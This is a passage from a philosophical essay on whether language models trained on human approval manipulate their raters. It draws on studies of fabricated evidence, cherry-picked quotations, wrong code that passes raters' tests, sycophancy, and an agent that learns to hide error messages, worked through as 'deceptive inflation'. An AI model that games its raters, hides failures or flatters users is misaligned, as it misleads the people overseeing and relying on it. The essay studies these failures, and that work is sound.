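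Finally, the account should guide design. Klenk compares concepts of manipulation to searchlights, because each brings some problems into view and leaves others in the dark. A developer who thinks manipulation is hidden influence might add a disclaimer, which would do nothing about social pressure that the target can already see. Kenton and colleagues proposed in 2021 to define manipulation very broadly and guard against everything, which may seem safer. They conceded that their definition might be too wide, and Klenk adds that it could overburden designers with requirements.

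### Fitting the word and being useful

These tests can conflict, and Klenk's distinction between two standards for choosing a concept helps explain why. On the narrow standard, a concept of manipulation is appropriate if it captures all cases of manipulation and nothing else, even if it has no practical use. On the broad standard, moral and practical considerations also count. For example, calling a product manipulative may expose it to public scrutiny or regulation, which could be a reason to prefer a concept that applies to it. The first two tests mostly belong to the narrow standard, and the other three to the broad one. Klenk leaves open how much weight practical considerations should have against accuracy.

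Usefulness alone is a poor guide to defining manipulation. Suppose a developer defined it as any feature of an answer that raises the false positive rate. This definition needs no theory of machine intentions, the developer could apply it with a gold label and some raters, and it identifies exactly what to remove. But clear writing probably raises the false positive rate too, since a clearly argued mistake is more convincing than a muddled one. The definition would wrongly count clarity as manipulation, even in an honest mistake, so a developer who followed it would train models to write badly.

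An account might match ordinary usage perfectly for salespeople and politicians but be unusable for language models, because it relies on motives that nobody knows how to find in them. It seems reasonable to ask first that an account give roughly the right verdicts and explain them well, and then to use the practical tests to choose between accounts that meet both requirements.

### Verdicts that are themselves in dispute

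"Roughly" is necessary because people disagree about some of the verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges this when discussing Irving's tactics for changing Tonya's plans. Making her feel guilty may not be manipulative if her plan is seriously immoral, and a well-supported theory might lead us to revise our judgments about other tactics.

The verdicts on three of the controls are fairly secure, and an account that gets any of them wrong has a serious problem. Polish does not make a correct answer with genuine evidence manipulative, an honest mistake is not manipulation, and gibberish that no person would fall for does not manipulate any person.

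Invented statistics and hidden error messages look like the clearest cases of manipulation, partly because we tend to imagine a person doing the same thing. Anyone who pictures a consultant making up figures to win over a client has already assumed a motive, and whether the model has such a motive is still in question. It is easy to make the same mistake with the cherry-picked quotation.

The other cases are less clear. Writing tangled code is manipulation if the aim is to get it past a reviewer, but otherwise it is just bad programming. Agreeing with a user might be manipulation, or it might be weakness, as it often is in people. The program that passes the rater's tests contains no argument or appeal to anyone, and is wrong only in places the rater did not check. With the clumsy fabrication, it is unclear whether a failed attempt counts as manipulation or only as attempted manipulation.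 If an account gives an unexpected verdict on one of these cases but explains it well, the verdict should count for little against the account.

A survey would not settle what counts as manipulation. Klenk cites early research in which people's judgments about manipulation varied with the context, and notes that these judgments sometimes differ strikingly from philosophers' definitions. An AI system might also change what its users count as manipulation, and designers should not then revise the definition to match. Developers could ask raters to label manipulative answers and train the model to avoid them, an option Klenk also considers. But this relies on raters to spot manipulation, and the raters who approved the invented statistics and the selective quotation had not noticed anything wrong.

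## Does the model bypass the rater's reason?

The rater who approved the invented statistics about open-access journals had read them, taken them as evidence and drawn a conclusion. The bypassing account may have trouble with this case, depending on what "bypassing" means. Philosophers have meant at least three things by it. On a literal version, the influence skips deliberation. On a non-rational version, the target deliberates, but something other than a reason helps determine the outcome. On a damage version, the influence makes the target's deliberation less responsive to reasons.

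"Reason" here means roughly what Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, calls the rational capacities. These let people revise their beliefs logically, judge options against what they believe and value, adjust to new information, and act on the result.

### Influence that skips deliberation

In an example Gorin takes from the philosopher Alfred Mele, a dean wants a professor called Beth to work harder. The dean hires psychologists who brainwash her, instilling the motives of a very industrious scholar and removing the values that held her back. Beth's reason plays no part in the change, so she has no chance to accept or reject it. Subliminal advertising would be similar if it worked the way people imagine. The literal version explains well what is wrong in such cases, which are easy to distinguish from honest argument.

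The idea that the model bypasses reason does not fit the raters. Readers searched the passage and wrote down reasons for their verdicts, and programmers wrote tests and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The written reasons are fairly weak evidence, because people can be wrong about what moved them, and a rater swayed by a confident tone might sincerely say the statistics were convincing. The tests are better evidence. Wen and colleagues report that the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests. Raters' verdicts followed the test results, which would be strange if the model had bypassed their reason.

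None of the seven routes to unearned approval counts as manipulation on this version. Even hiding error messages works only on someone who reads the log and infers that the installation succeeded. Agreeing with a user's opinion comes closest, since a pleased user may click thumbs-up without thinking. The literal version is right about the secure controls, but only because it counts almost nothing as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same objection with an everyday case, in which none of Irving's tactics for changing Tonya's plans completely bypasses her deliberation.

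However, Wen and colleagues had screened out readers who agreed with whatever the model argued, and those are the readers whose reason the model might literally have bypassed. A lab could look for such raters by replacing an answer's argument with an irrelevant one of the same length and confidence. If a rater approves just as often, the argument's content wasn't affecting their approval.

Gorin's main counterexample suggests that the misfit is not unique to this experiment. Jones, a presidential candidate, is very sceptical about God and Scripture but quotes the Bible at public appearances to win over religious conservatives. They infer that he is like them, which gives them an apparent reason to vote for him. Jones has plausibly manipulated these voters, yet his tactic depends on their rational capacities, because the quotations would not move voters who could not draw the inference. Similarly,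 invented statistics would not sway a rater who had no idea that figures can support a claim.

### Influence by non-rational means

The non-rational version contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion. If persuasion works by giving reasons, manipulation might be influence that brings something else into the deliberation, such as fear, flattery or an air of authority. The target still thinks, but reaches the conclusion partly because of something that does not support it. This naturally describes a user who approves an answer because it agrees with them, since the pleasure of being agreed with is not evidence that the answer is right.

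This view has trouble with correct answers that are as polished as the misleading ones. If an assured tone wins approval for a wrong answer by non-rational means, it does the same for a right one, so the right answer counts as manipulative too. A defender could reply that polish is some evidence of correctness, because people who know a subject tend to write about it clearly. But then polish is also a reason to approve the wrong answer, and the objection that it wins approval by non-rational means no longer holds.

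The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives similar examples from outside AI. Graphic pictures of what smoking does may add no information, and appealing to the Golden Rule means getting people to imagine how something would feel, but neither is obviously manipulative. One could widen "reason" to include fitting emotions, but one would then have to say which emotional appeals are fitting, which is close to the question the account was supposed to answer.

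The non-rational version also misses most of the raters' mistakes, because feelings didn't cause them. An invented quotation persuades because a real one would be a good reason, and a program that passes a test gives the rater some evidence.

Klenk also objects to any view on which manipulation bypasses conscious deliberation. People accept much testimony at face value once they trust the source. They also use rules of thumb without thinking, such as favouring an option they recognise, which is sensible when the options they recognise tend to be better. Trusting testimony and using a helpful rule of thumb both bypass deliberation, but neither involves manipulation. Raters could hardly work without them, since a reader with three minutes and a long story has to take part of the answer on trust.

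The best reply is that using a shortcut can be a way of reasoning well. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) argues this about nudges, small changes to how a choice is presented that steer people towards one option. Many of the rules of thumb that nudges rely on are good rules, and people can drop them when they see a better way to reason. The same goes for testimony, provided that listeners would withdraw their trust if they learned that the source was unreliable. This answers Klenk's objection, but it changes the question from whether raters stopped to deliberate to whether their methods, shortcuts included, still led them towards the right verdict.

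A lab that accepted the non-rational version would keep an answer's claims and evidence fixed, vary its tone, layout and flattery, and measure how much raters' approval changed. It would find an effect on both right and wrong answers, and the account doesn't specify which part of that effect is objectionable.

### Influence that damages deliberation

Several philosophers now hold that manipulation makes a person's reasoning worse instead of bypassing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects their definitions. Jason Hanna (2015) suggests that at least some manipulation is the intentional use of non-rational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". A polished correct answer is not this kind of manipulation as long as the polish doesn't worsen the rater's deliberation. Massimo Renzo (2025) goes further, holding that manipulators use people's ability to act on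 reasons to undermine their efforts to respond to those reasons properly. The target then either fails to do what they have reason to do or does it for the wrong reason.

Renzo's second possibility matters for raters. If the invented statistics had supported the correct answer, the rater would have reached the right verdict, and there would be no problem on an account that considers only verdicts. On Renzo's view, the rater's reasoning would still have suffered because it relied on made-up figures.

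Gorin (2018) describes manipulation slightly differently, as influence which "deliberately fails to track reasons". On this account the fault lies in the influence, so the target can reason flawlessly and still be manipulated. This fits a model that agrees with whatever the user thinks. A user who favours B and hears that B is correct will sensibly treat this as a second opinion. But the model would have argued for A if the user had favoured A, so its agreement depends on the user's opinion and is no evidence that B is correct.

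All three definitions mention intention or deliberateness. We can ask whether the raters' reasoning suffered in the way these philosophers describe without first settling whether a model can act intentionally or deliberately.

### Which reasons count?

To say that someone responds badly to reasons, we need to know which reasons they should have responded to. Gorin distinguishes two views of what reason is for. One is that it serves people's aims, given what they already believe and value. The other is that it guides them towards whatever the reasons support, including reasons they don't know about.

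One standard is whether the rater's own reasons, meaning their beliefs and the evidence in front of them, support approving the answer. An honest mistake meets this standard, since the model quotes the passage fairly, the evidence seems to favour its answer, and the rater approves on reasonable grounds. The invented statistics meet it in much the same way. A rater who has no cause to doubt the figures, and takes them to bear on the question, also has reason to approve, so one of the clearest cases of manipulation doesn't count as manipulation under this standard.

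The objective standard has the opposite fault. An argument might quote a passage fairly and draw the conclusion the evidence seems to favour. Under this standard, the argument is unobjectionable if the gold label agrees with that conclusion, but counts as damage if the label disagrees, because it has then led the rater away from what they had most reason to say. The model's conduct and the rater's thinking are the same in both cases, and it is hard to believe that manipulation depends on this kind of luck. Adding a requirement of intention would excuse the honest mistake, but then intention alone would distinguish manipulation from honest error.

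A standard between these two seems more workable. One could ask what reasons the rater would have had if the model had reported its evidence faithfully. The honest mistake passes because the model did so. Invented statistics fail, whichever answer they support. Whether the cherry-picked quotation passes depends on what the model left out.

The argument about hybrid journals is harder to classify, because the rater could have found its fallacy in the text and may just have reasoned badly. But the starting model had argued for the same wrong answer and mentioned that hybrid journals mix "green" and "gold" practices. A rater who read that version saw at once that if hybrid journals are a mix, that cannot be what distinguishes them in the way the answer claimed. Wen and colleagues point out that the trained model's argument left out the evidence that would have exposed the fallacy. This omission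 seems to have misled the rater at least as much as the bad logic did.

*The Right to One's Own Reasons* (2025), an article on social media and autonomy, sets a separate requirement that people's reasons cohere with their commitments and life plans. This hardly matters for a paid rater deciding whether characters in a story are robots, but it matters a good deal for a user who is in a passing mood to leave their job and asks a sycophantic model, which encourages them. The user may have a real reason to leave, but one unconnected to anything else they care about.

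### Leaving out the evidence

People can damage someone's reasoning without saying anything false. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna arguing with Bob about abortion. Anna knows some true facts about fetal development that she thinks would mislead Bob into rejecting her position, so she keeps quiet about them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and gives five conditions for it:

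1. The persuader aims to convince someone of a thesis.
2. The persuader believes the thesis is true and justified.
3. The persuader knows of accurate information that the listener might take as important evidence against it.
4. The persuader deliberately leaves this information out, for fear that it will lead the listener to the wrong conclusion.
5. The listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

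Breakey's explanation of why this is manipulation supports the bypassing account. People can protect themselves against an advertisement's catchy jingle by stepping back and thinking the matter over. This would not protect Bob, because Anna has interfered with what he would reason from. He may reason faultlessly and still reach the conclusion she steered him toward.

The story about the Belphins meets some of these conditions better than others. The trained model argued that the Belphins are aliens and quoted fragments that seemed to fit. The rater could consult the story but had no time to read it all, so they could easily miss anything the argument left out. It is unclear whether the model "believed" the thesis, but this matters little, because someone who leaves out contrary evidence when arguing for a claim they know to be false misleads people more straightforwardly than someone who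 believes the claim, and is hardly less manipulative.

The condition about knowledge is more of a problem because the training code cut most passages short, so the model may never have received the part of the story that settled the question. If two models produced the same selective quotation, but one had the whole story in its input and the other had only the opening, only the first would have withheld anything. A lab can check this condition without any theory of machine belief by looking at what text the model received.

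Selecting evidence does not by itself amount to suppressing the rest. Breakey allows that people with limited space may concentrate on the evidence they find most telling, though this excuse weakens once they have had plenty of room to mention the rest. A model writing a short argument has some claim to the excuse, but it is a poor one if the model omits the sentence that says the Belphins are robots.

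A lawyer in court doesn't manipulate anyone in this way, because everyone knows that lawyers present one side. Wen and colleagues' raters knew that each answer came with an argument for it, so they were arguably listening to an advocate, but the argument opened with "I think Answer B is right", which sounds more like a sincere opinion than a lawyer's brief. Breakey holds that rational manipulation remains possible when expectations are unclear, and that seems right here. The damage version probably applies best to cherry-picking by a model that had the contrary evidence.

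### Sound reasoning from rigged evidence

The wrong program that passes all of the rater's tests might still be manipulative, even though it contains no argument and leaves out no evidence. An example by the philosopher Joel Rudinow, which Noggle discusses, helps show how. Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him. The admitting officer refuses, so Smith announces that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. The police talk him down and bring him back half an hour later, and the clinic admits him.

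Smith manipulates the police and the admitting officer in different ways. He gets the police to believe that he is a danger to himself. The admitting officer has heard the plan and need not believe this, but no longer has an acceptable alternative to admitting him. Noggle calls the first kind of influence psychological manipulation and the second situational. The political scientist William Riker described the situational kind as "structuring the world so you can win". His examples include a chairperson who arranges the order of votes to get a preferred result, without changing what any voter wants.

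Like the police, the rater with the four tests watched a real event, drew a sensible conclusion from it, and was wrong because the event was poor evidence of what it seemed to show. Everything the rater observed was true, since the program did pass the tests. But unlike Smith, who staged a scene for an audience, the model never saw the rater's tests. Training changed the kind of wrong program that reached the rater.

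Training can make a good rating method unreliable. As an invented example, suppose that half of all programs are correct and that correct programs always pass the rater's tests. If wrong programs pass 10% of the time, a program that passes has a 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) = 91% chance of being correct. If training raises the pass rate of wrong programs to 80%, that chance falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4) = 56%. A rater who approves passing programs with 91% confidence is right to be that confident before the training but far too confident after it, even though their method hasn't changed.

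The tangled program also puts the rater in a position closer to the admitting officer's. Noggle compares situational manipulation to a trap, which closes off options, and psychological manipulation to a trick, which leaves the options open but gets the target to choose the wrong one. Code that nobody can follow in ten minutes closes off the option of checking it by reading, so the rater has only the tests. The agent that hides its error messages also arranges what the rater sees, leaving a clean log that would normally be a good sign.

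Whether any of this damages the rater's reason depends on what counts as reason. If it is only what goes on in the rater's head, the tests case involves no damage. If it includes the connection between the rater's methods and the truth, training has damaged it badly. The wider view is attractive because it explains why Bob has been wronged even though his logic is fine, but it is too broad. When the trained model handled unusual inputs more carefully, raters lost a warning sign. That also weakened the connection between their methods and the truth, but fixing a real fault should not be called manipulation.

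One way to separate these changes is to ask whether they would be worth making if no rater ever looked. Handling unusual inputs properly would be, but redirecting the error messages would not, because the installation would still be broken. The question is sensible, but it is about why the output has a certain feature and does not involve the rater's reason.

### Measuring the damage, and manipulation without any

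A lab that adopted the damage version would measure how well raters' approval separates right answers from wrong ones, before and after training. In the programming task, approval did separate them less well after training. A drop like this is not enough evidence by itself, because fixing obvious blunders can also cause one. The lab could compare the model with one trained on the gold label, since that training also removes blunders. It could also show raters the strongest contrary evidence that the model had in its input but left out of its answer, and count how many change their verdict.

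If Gorin is right, even a perfect measurement would miss one kind of manipulation. Suppose someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months and needs you to trust them by then. In the meantime, they give you sensible advice, sound arguments and claims you can easily check, but they have to leave the country before they can tell the lie. Gorin thinks it plausible that they were manipulating you all along, even though every reason they gave you was good and your trust was well founded.

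This suggests that manipulation need not damage reasoning, and that a sound argument can be part of manipulation when the person giving it cares only about its effect. A lab that tracked your verdicts over those two months would probably have recorded an improvement. This does not make the polished correct answer manipulative, because in that case the answer serves no plan.

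## Is the influence hidden from the rater?

The target of Gorin's patient liar reasons well but doesn't know the purpose of the two months of good advice. If this is manipulation, the problem seems to be what the target doesn't know. The covertness account generalises this idea.

### What the target could notice

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, count an influence as hidden if the target is not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting their decision. The second condition matters because people overlook many influences that they would notice as soon as they looked.

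Their full definition also requires that the influence is intentional and exploits weaknesses in how the target makes decisions. But hiddenness is what separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, since people who argue with us or threaten us usually do so openly. Deception counts as a kind of manipulation because planting a false belief is a way to influence someone covertly. Tempting someone or making them feel guilty also counts if the target isn't aware of the influence.

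An older version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Alan Strudler (2005), adds the condition that the influence works only because the person is unaware of it. Strudler meant this as one sufficient condition for manipulation, but it suggests a useful experiment in which researchers tell people about the influence and see whether it stops working.

Other philosophers think that only the influencer's intention has to be hidden. According to Radim Belohrad (2019), manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Gregory Whitfield (2020) says that they use methods that obscure their intentions and let them deny having them. This view fits the patient liar, whose target knows that they are receiving advice and is wrong only about its purpose. Applying it to a language model depends on whether the model has intentions. The nearest substitute for an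 intention that avoids this question is the reason training favoured the model's wording.

### Four things a rater might not know

Klenk objects that the account is of little use until we know what exactly must stay hidden. It could be the outcome that the influencer wants, the psychological mechanism, or the way the influence came about. For raters, it helps to distinguish four possibilities:

- that the output argues for a verdict, instead of simply reporting something
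- that the output is wrong, or rests on false evidence
- how the wording works on the rater, for instance through an assured tone
- that training selected the wording because it won approval

The table applies each of these to the eleven cases.

| Case | That it argues for a verdict | That it is wrong | How it works on the rater | That training selected it for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fabricated statistics | open | hidden | partly hidden | hidden |
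| 2. Cherry-picked quotation | open | hidden | partly hidden | hidden |
| 3. Subtle fallacy | open | partly hidden | partly hidden | hidden |
| 4. Program that passes the rater's tests | open | hidden | open | hidden |
| 5. Tangled program | open | hidden | open | unclear |
| 6. Agreement with the user | open | hidden | probably hidden | hidden |
| 7. Hidden error messages | hidden | hidden | open | hidden |
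| 8. Polished correct answer | open | nothing to hide | partly hidden | hidden |
| 9. Honest mistake | open | hidden | partly hidden | nothing to hide |
| 10. Clumsy fabrication | open | open | open | nothing to hide |
| 11. Gibberish | no human target | no human target | no human target | no human target |

Some of these entries are judgment calls. The fallacy is only partly hidden because the rater can see the faulty steps but not the evidence that would expose them. Selection is unclear for the tangled program because the limit on program length may have caused the tangle.

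If manipulation requires hiding the attempt to argue for a verdict, almost none of the cases qualify. Readers knew they were looking at an argument for an answer, and programmers knew the program was a proposed solution. The exception is the agent's log, which appears to be a neutral record.

If influence counts as hidden whenever the rater is unaware of the error, far more cases qualify, but so do honest mistakes. A rater who approves a fair argument for a wrong answer is as unaware of the error as one who approves invented figures.

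Whether raters notice how the wording influences them is no better a criterion. Raters could say that the statistics or the logic had convinced them, but they probably did not notice how much a confident tone had helped, and this is also true when the answer is correct. An influence can go unnoticed and still be legitimate, as with the rules of thumb that Klenk defends.

Selection for approval does better because it excludes the honest mistake, whose argument follows the evidence, and the clumsy fabrication, which comes from a model that has not been through reinforcement learning. But it still counts the polished correct answer as manipulation, because training favoured that answer's polish too. It is also hard to say who would have to be informed. Professional raters presumably know that developers train models on ratings, but they don't know which features of the wording training favoured.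 Developers usually don't know either, so the influence of nearly every model trained on approval would be covert.

Requiring both a hidden error and hidden selection for approval would sort the cases quite well, but the second requirement adds very little. A rater who knew all about the training but still could not tell that the figures were invented would be misled just as badly, and it would be strange to say that this rater was no longer being manipulated.

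### Is an error easy to notice in three minutes?

The raters in Wen and colleagues' study could consult the full passage, but they had three minutes, and most people would need about fifteen to read it. Their access to the passage is therefore only weak evidence that nothing was hidden from them.

Whether a rater can expose an error in three minutes depends on the kind of error. A rater can expose an invented quotation by searching for it. To expose a cherry-picked quotation, the rater has to find a sentence the argument leaves out, without knowing where it is or whether it exists. The cherry-picked quotation is therefore better hidden, although inventing evidence seems worse. A defender of the account can reply that the account only identifies manipulation, and that lying may be worse for other reasons. This seems fair, but then the account won't explain why invented statistics are among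 the clearest cases.

The researchers also set the time limit. With thirty minutes, raters could easily have noticed many of the same errors. It would be odd if a developer could make a model's answers manipulative by shortening the time limit, without changing the answers. This is less odd if the model learned its style from people working under the same limit, because its answers would then be adapted to what such people miss.

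The raters' task also differs from the one Susser and colleagues imagine, in which a person tries to understand what is influencing them. The raters were trying to find out whether an answer was right, and someone who spends three minutes searching a story has no time left to wonder why the answer appeals to them.

Perhaps we shouldn't draw a sharp line between hidden and open influence. Susser and colleagues allow that manipulation may come in degrees, and Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. On this view, training made the errors in the reading task better hidden but not completely hidden, since raters still rejected about a third of them.

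### When the rater cannot see what happened

If an agent's log leaves out what went wrong, more time won't help a rater who judges the agent from that log. Lang and colleagues analyse this situation mathematically and call it partial observability. The rater sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever outcome seems better given that belief. Standard RLHF treats these preferences as judgments of what actually happened, so with unlimited data it trains the model to maximise how good its work looks, on average, to the rater.

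Call this the apparent value of the model's behaviour, as opposed to its true value. The rater overestimates some outcomes and underestimates others, so on average:

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

If the behaviour that looks best differs from the behaviour that is best, the one that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value, so the left side of the equation must be larger for it. That can happen only if overestimation is higher, underestimation is lower, or both. This is the core of Lang and colleagues' main theorem, which assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. They call the increase in overestimation "deceptive inflation". When a model reduces underestimation but also lowers true value, they call it "overjustification".

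In the paper's example of deceptive inflation, an agent hides error messages. It has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can now stop or try to install another package, CUDA. Success earns another 10 points. Failure loses 5, or 6 if the agent hides it, because the rater dislikes concealment. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time.

1. If the agent tries the installation and logs any error, the total is 11 when it works and −4 when it fails. The average is 3.5, and the rater sees exactly what happened, so the apparent value is also 3.5.
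2. If the agent suppresses error messages, the total is 11 when the installation works and −5 when it fails. The true average is 3, so hiding errors is worse.
3. After a hidden failure, the log shows only that the driver installed correctly. The rater would see the same log if the agent had stopped after the driver, which is worth 1.
4. Suppose the rater thinks these two explanations equally likely. The silent log then looks worth the average of 1 and −5, which is −2. A visible failure is worth −4, so the silent log looks better.
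5. The apparent value of hiding errors is therefore the average of 11 and −2, or 4.5. This beats the 3.5 for honest logging, and training favours hiding.

Lang and colleagues ran this example with a simulated rater, and the agent learned to hide its errors. The rater would prefer an error message to silence, and so favor honest logging, only if they put the chance of a hidden failure above five in six.

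Greater suspicion can cause a different problem, overjustification, in which the agent accepts a worse result in order to show the rater what it did. Suppose that the installation works only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the driver and take its 1 point. If the rater is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure, stopping looks worth −4.4. Trying the installation in full view is worth −2.5, which is much worse than stopping but looks better to the rater. Training then favours an installation that will probably fail, because the rater can see that nothing was hidden. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting documenting last week's work, which informs the supervisor but leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

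The covertness account handles the hidden error well. The rater knows about the trick and thinks it as likely as not that the agent used it, but cannot find out whether it did so this time. The example shows that "unaware" has to mean unaware of the particular instance, since a rater can know that a model might be misleading them and still be misled.

Overjustification is harder to classify. The agent conceals nothing about what it did, and the rater ends up with a more accurate picture. Most versions of the account don't count this as manipulation, which seems right for the student who over-explains. But the agent still runs a pointless installation purely for the rater's benefit, and the rater may not realise this.

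If the rater knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would be the same. In the first example, a rater who knew that the agent always tries the installation and hides failures would take silence to mean failure, and would give hiding its true value of 3 points. Lang and colleagues consider such a rater unrealistic. Susser and colleagues make the related point that telling people they are a target is not enough, because they would also need to know who is influencing them, how, and why. Whether cruder warnings help raters is a question for interface design.

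The mathematics greatly simplifies how raters think. Real people do not calculate expected values over everything that might have happened, and Lang and colleagues doubt that anyone forms beliefs in such detail. The result is best read as explaining how the incentive arises. It doesn't assume that the model intends to deceive, or show how often real training produces the incentive.

### Manipulation in plain sight

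Some manipulation does not seem to be hidden. An estate agent bakes cookies before a viewing so that the house smells homely, and the buyers know why but are still drawn to the house. A company makes its subscription so tiresome to cancel that customers give up, even though they know what it is doing. Klenk uses both examples against the covertness account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, and notes that the intention behind them is often as plain as the influence.

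Susser and colleagues reply that people who openly tempt others or make them feel guilty have usually tried to hide it and failed. On their view, we may call such people manipulative because they often try to manipulate others, but strictly speaking they succeed only when the target is unaware. This is plausible for the cookies, since the estate agent would probably prefer that nobody noticed. It doesn't work for the subscription, because the company has no need to hide obstacles that wear customers down just as well when they are visible.

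The tangled program resembles the tiresome cancellation in that the obstacle was visible. Raters did not know that the program was wrong, but they knew that its tangled code was stopping them from checking it. Flattery may also work on users who notice it. A user can recognise that a chatbot praises everyone, enjoy the praise anyway, and click thumbs-up.

Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if manipulation is hidden by definition, exposing it ends it. This encourages people to tell potential victims to be more vigilant when they should be regulating the manipulator. But a definition of manipulation need not determine who should prevent it. Susser and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, and they want limits on data collection and more scepticism about personalised services as well as greater awareness.

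The objection is stronger for raters, though, because finding errors is their job. A developer who accepted the covertness account could easily treat each convincing wrong answer as a rater's failure of vigilance, and retrain the raters instead of changing the reward. The account also makes manipulation depend on the rater's skill, since the same answer might manipulate a beginner but not an expert.

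### Asking raters what influenced them

Carroll and colleagues argue that asking raters whether they noticed the influence is an unreliable way to measure covertness. People may be wrong about how a system works, and so may its designers. People also tend to agree with what a question suggests, so asking whether a system changed them in a particular way can prompt them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues propose measuring how well people understand the system instead, for example by having them predict its behaviour. That seems more objective, but someone could predict a chatbot's flattery perfectly and still not notice its effect on their own ratings.

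Psychologists have long doubted that people know why they choose as they do. *Aligning to Illusions*, the 2026 study of choice blindness, describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position, and they explained their choice by differences that did not exist.

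The 2026 study ran a similar test using the kind of task raters do. Fifty people recruited online read the start of a conversation, compared two AI responses and picked the better one. They then explained their choice on a new page that displayed the chosen response. For four of each person's choices, the page displayed the rejected response instead, under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants detected only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why people call Lucifer the "morning star" by linking the name to Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

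This is good evidence that raters can invent their written explanations, but two details make it weaker evidence about covert influence. Participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time, so many choices may have been nearly random, and people have little reason to remember such choices. The swap also came after the choice, so the study shows that people will defend a choice they did not make, but it does not show whether they knew what had influenced their actual choice. Some explanations matched the original response, which suggests that some participants partly remembered it.

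Replacing people with AI judges does not solve the problem. The same study had fifteen language models choose between responses and explain why, then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other one. Nine models almost always objected, and the other six accepted the false statement between 4% and 33% of the time. But a model may only need to reread the conversation to object. When the models gave their choices without reasoning, four became significantly more likely to accept the false statement, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When the experimenter described the choice correctly but pressed the model to change it, the median model did so 91% of the time. Most of these models are now well behind the best ones, so the exact rates may be out of date.

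A last experiment tested whether a developer would notice bad ratings by training two reward models on preference data in which a growing share of the labels was reversed at random. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy at predicting preferences by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected responses halved once about 16% were reversed. For the larger model, the gap halved at about 33%. With half of the labels reversed, which leaves no information in them, picking the response with the highest score was no better than picking at random, although that score kept rising as the model had more responses to choose from. These errors were artificial, and the human experiment does not show that real preference data contains errors on this scale, because its swaps affected the explanations and not the recorded choices.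 The reward model results do suggest that a developer who checks only accuracy could miss a good deal of damage.

Strudler's causal condition offers a way to measure covertness without relying on raters' self-reports. A lab could show the same answer to several groups of raters, telling one group that it argues for one side, another that its tone is unusually confident, and a third that training favoured answers that raters approve. If approval falls in one group, ignorance of that fact was raising approval. Telling raters that the evidence is false would presumably lower approval most. But telling them about an honest mistake would lower it too, so even a good measure of what was hidden would not show which answers were manipulative.

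## Does the model exploit the rater's biases?

The exploitation account holds that manipulation works by playing on a bias or other weakness of its target. It starts from a difference between flattery and a fair argument for a wrong answer. Both can win a rater's approval without the rater noticing a problem, but the argument relies on the rater's ability to follow evidence, while flattery relies on a liking for praise, which has nothing to do with whether the answer is right.

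### From Rudinow's definition to vulnerabilities

Joel Rudinow, who came up with the story of Smith and the psychiatric clinic, gave an early version of the account in 1978. He first defined manipulation as an attempt to influence someone's behaviour "by means of deception or pressure or by playing on a supposed weakness" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He then dropped pressure, because he thought it manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a weakness that leaves the target unable to resist. On this view, a child who nags manipulates a parent who can't bear the noise, but not one who barely hears it.

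That left two ways to manipulate someone, by deceiving them or by playing on a weakness. Several philosophers have since adopted similar definitions, although joining the two with "or" doesn't explain what they have in common. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum require the second, so on their definition even a hidden influence must exploit a vulnerability in how the target makes decisions. Shlomo Cohen (2025) thinks that exploiting a vulnerability makes an influence more like a clear case of manipulation, as secrecy and unwanted effects do, but that no single feature is necessary.

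Rudinow's word "supposed" refers to what the manipulator believes. A salesman who wrongly thinks a customer is vain can still try to manipulate her with compliments. For a language model, it is easier to ask whether the rater really has the weakness, and whether the answer wins approval because of it, than to ask what the model believes about the rater.

### What counts as a weakness?

Raters approve wrong answers for at least four reasons, and not all of them are faults:

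- A bias pulls the rater towards a verdict for something that is no evidence for it, or pulls harder than the evidence warrants. A user may rate an answer highly because it agrees with them.
- A reasonable heuristic relies on a cue that usually goes with correctness, such as a precise figure with a named source.
- A rater who lacks knowledge may not know a fact that would expose the error, or may have no access to it.
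- A rater who lacks time could have found the error but had to stop looking.

We can tell ignorance, hurry, heuristics and biases apart by asking what would correct the rater's verdict. Information helps a rater who lacks knowledge, and a longer session helps one who is in a hurry. A heuristic needs no correction as long as the cue it relies on stays reliable. A bias can persist even when the rater has enough information and time, although hurry probably makes it worse.

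Some limits of raters fit none of these descriptions. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people checking labels suggested by an AI system, found a weak tendency to report fewer errors than there were, which saved the checkers work. Extra pay for the best performers made no meaningful difference. The raters who failed to notice that someone had swapped their choices showed a limit of memory or attention. A model cannot easily exploit a limit like that, because it does not favor any particular kind of answer.

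Rating errors that favour no particular kind of answer can still bias a reward model trained on them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 in a reward model trained on the original labels to 0.39 in one trained on labels made uninformative by reversing half of them. So a reward model can favour long answers even if its raters don't.

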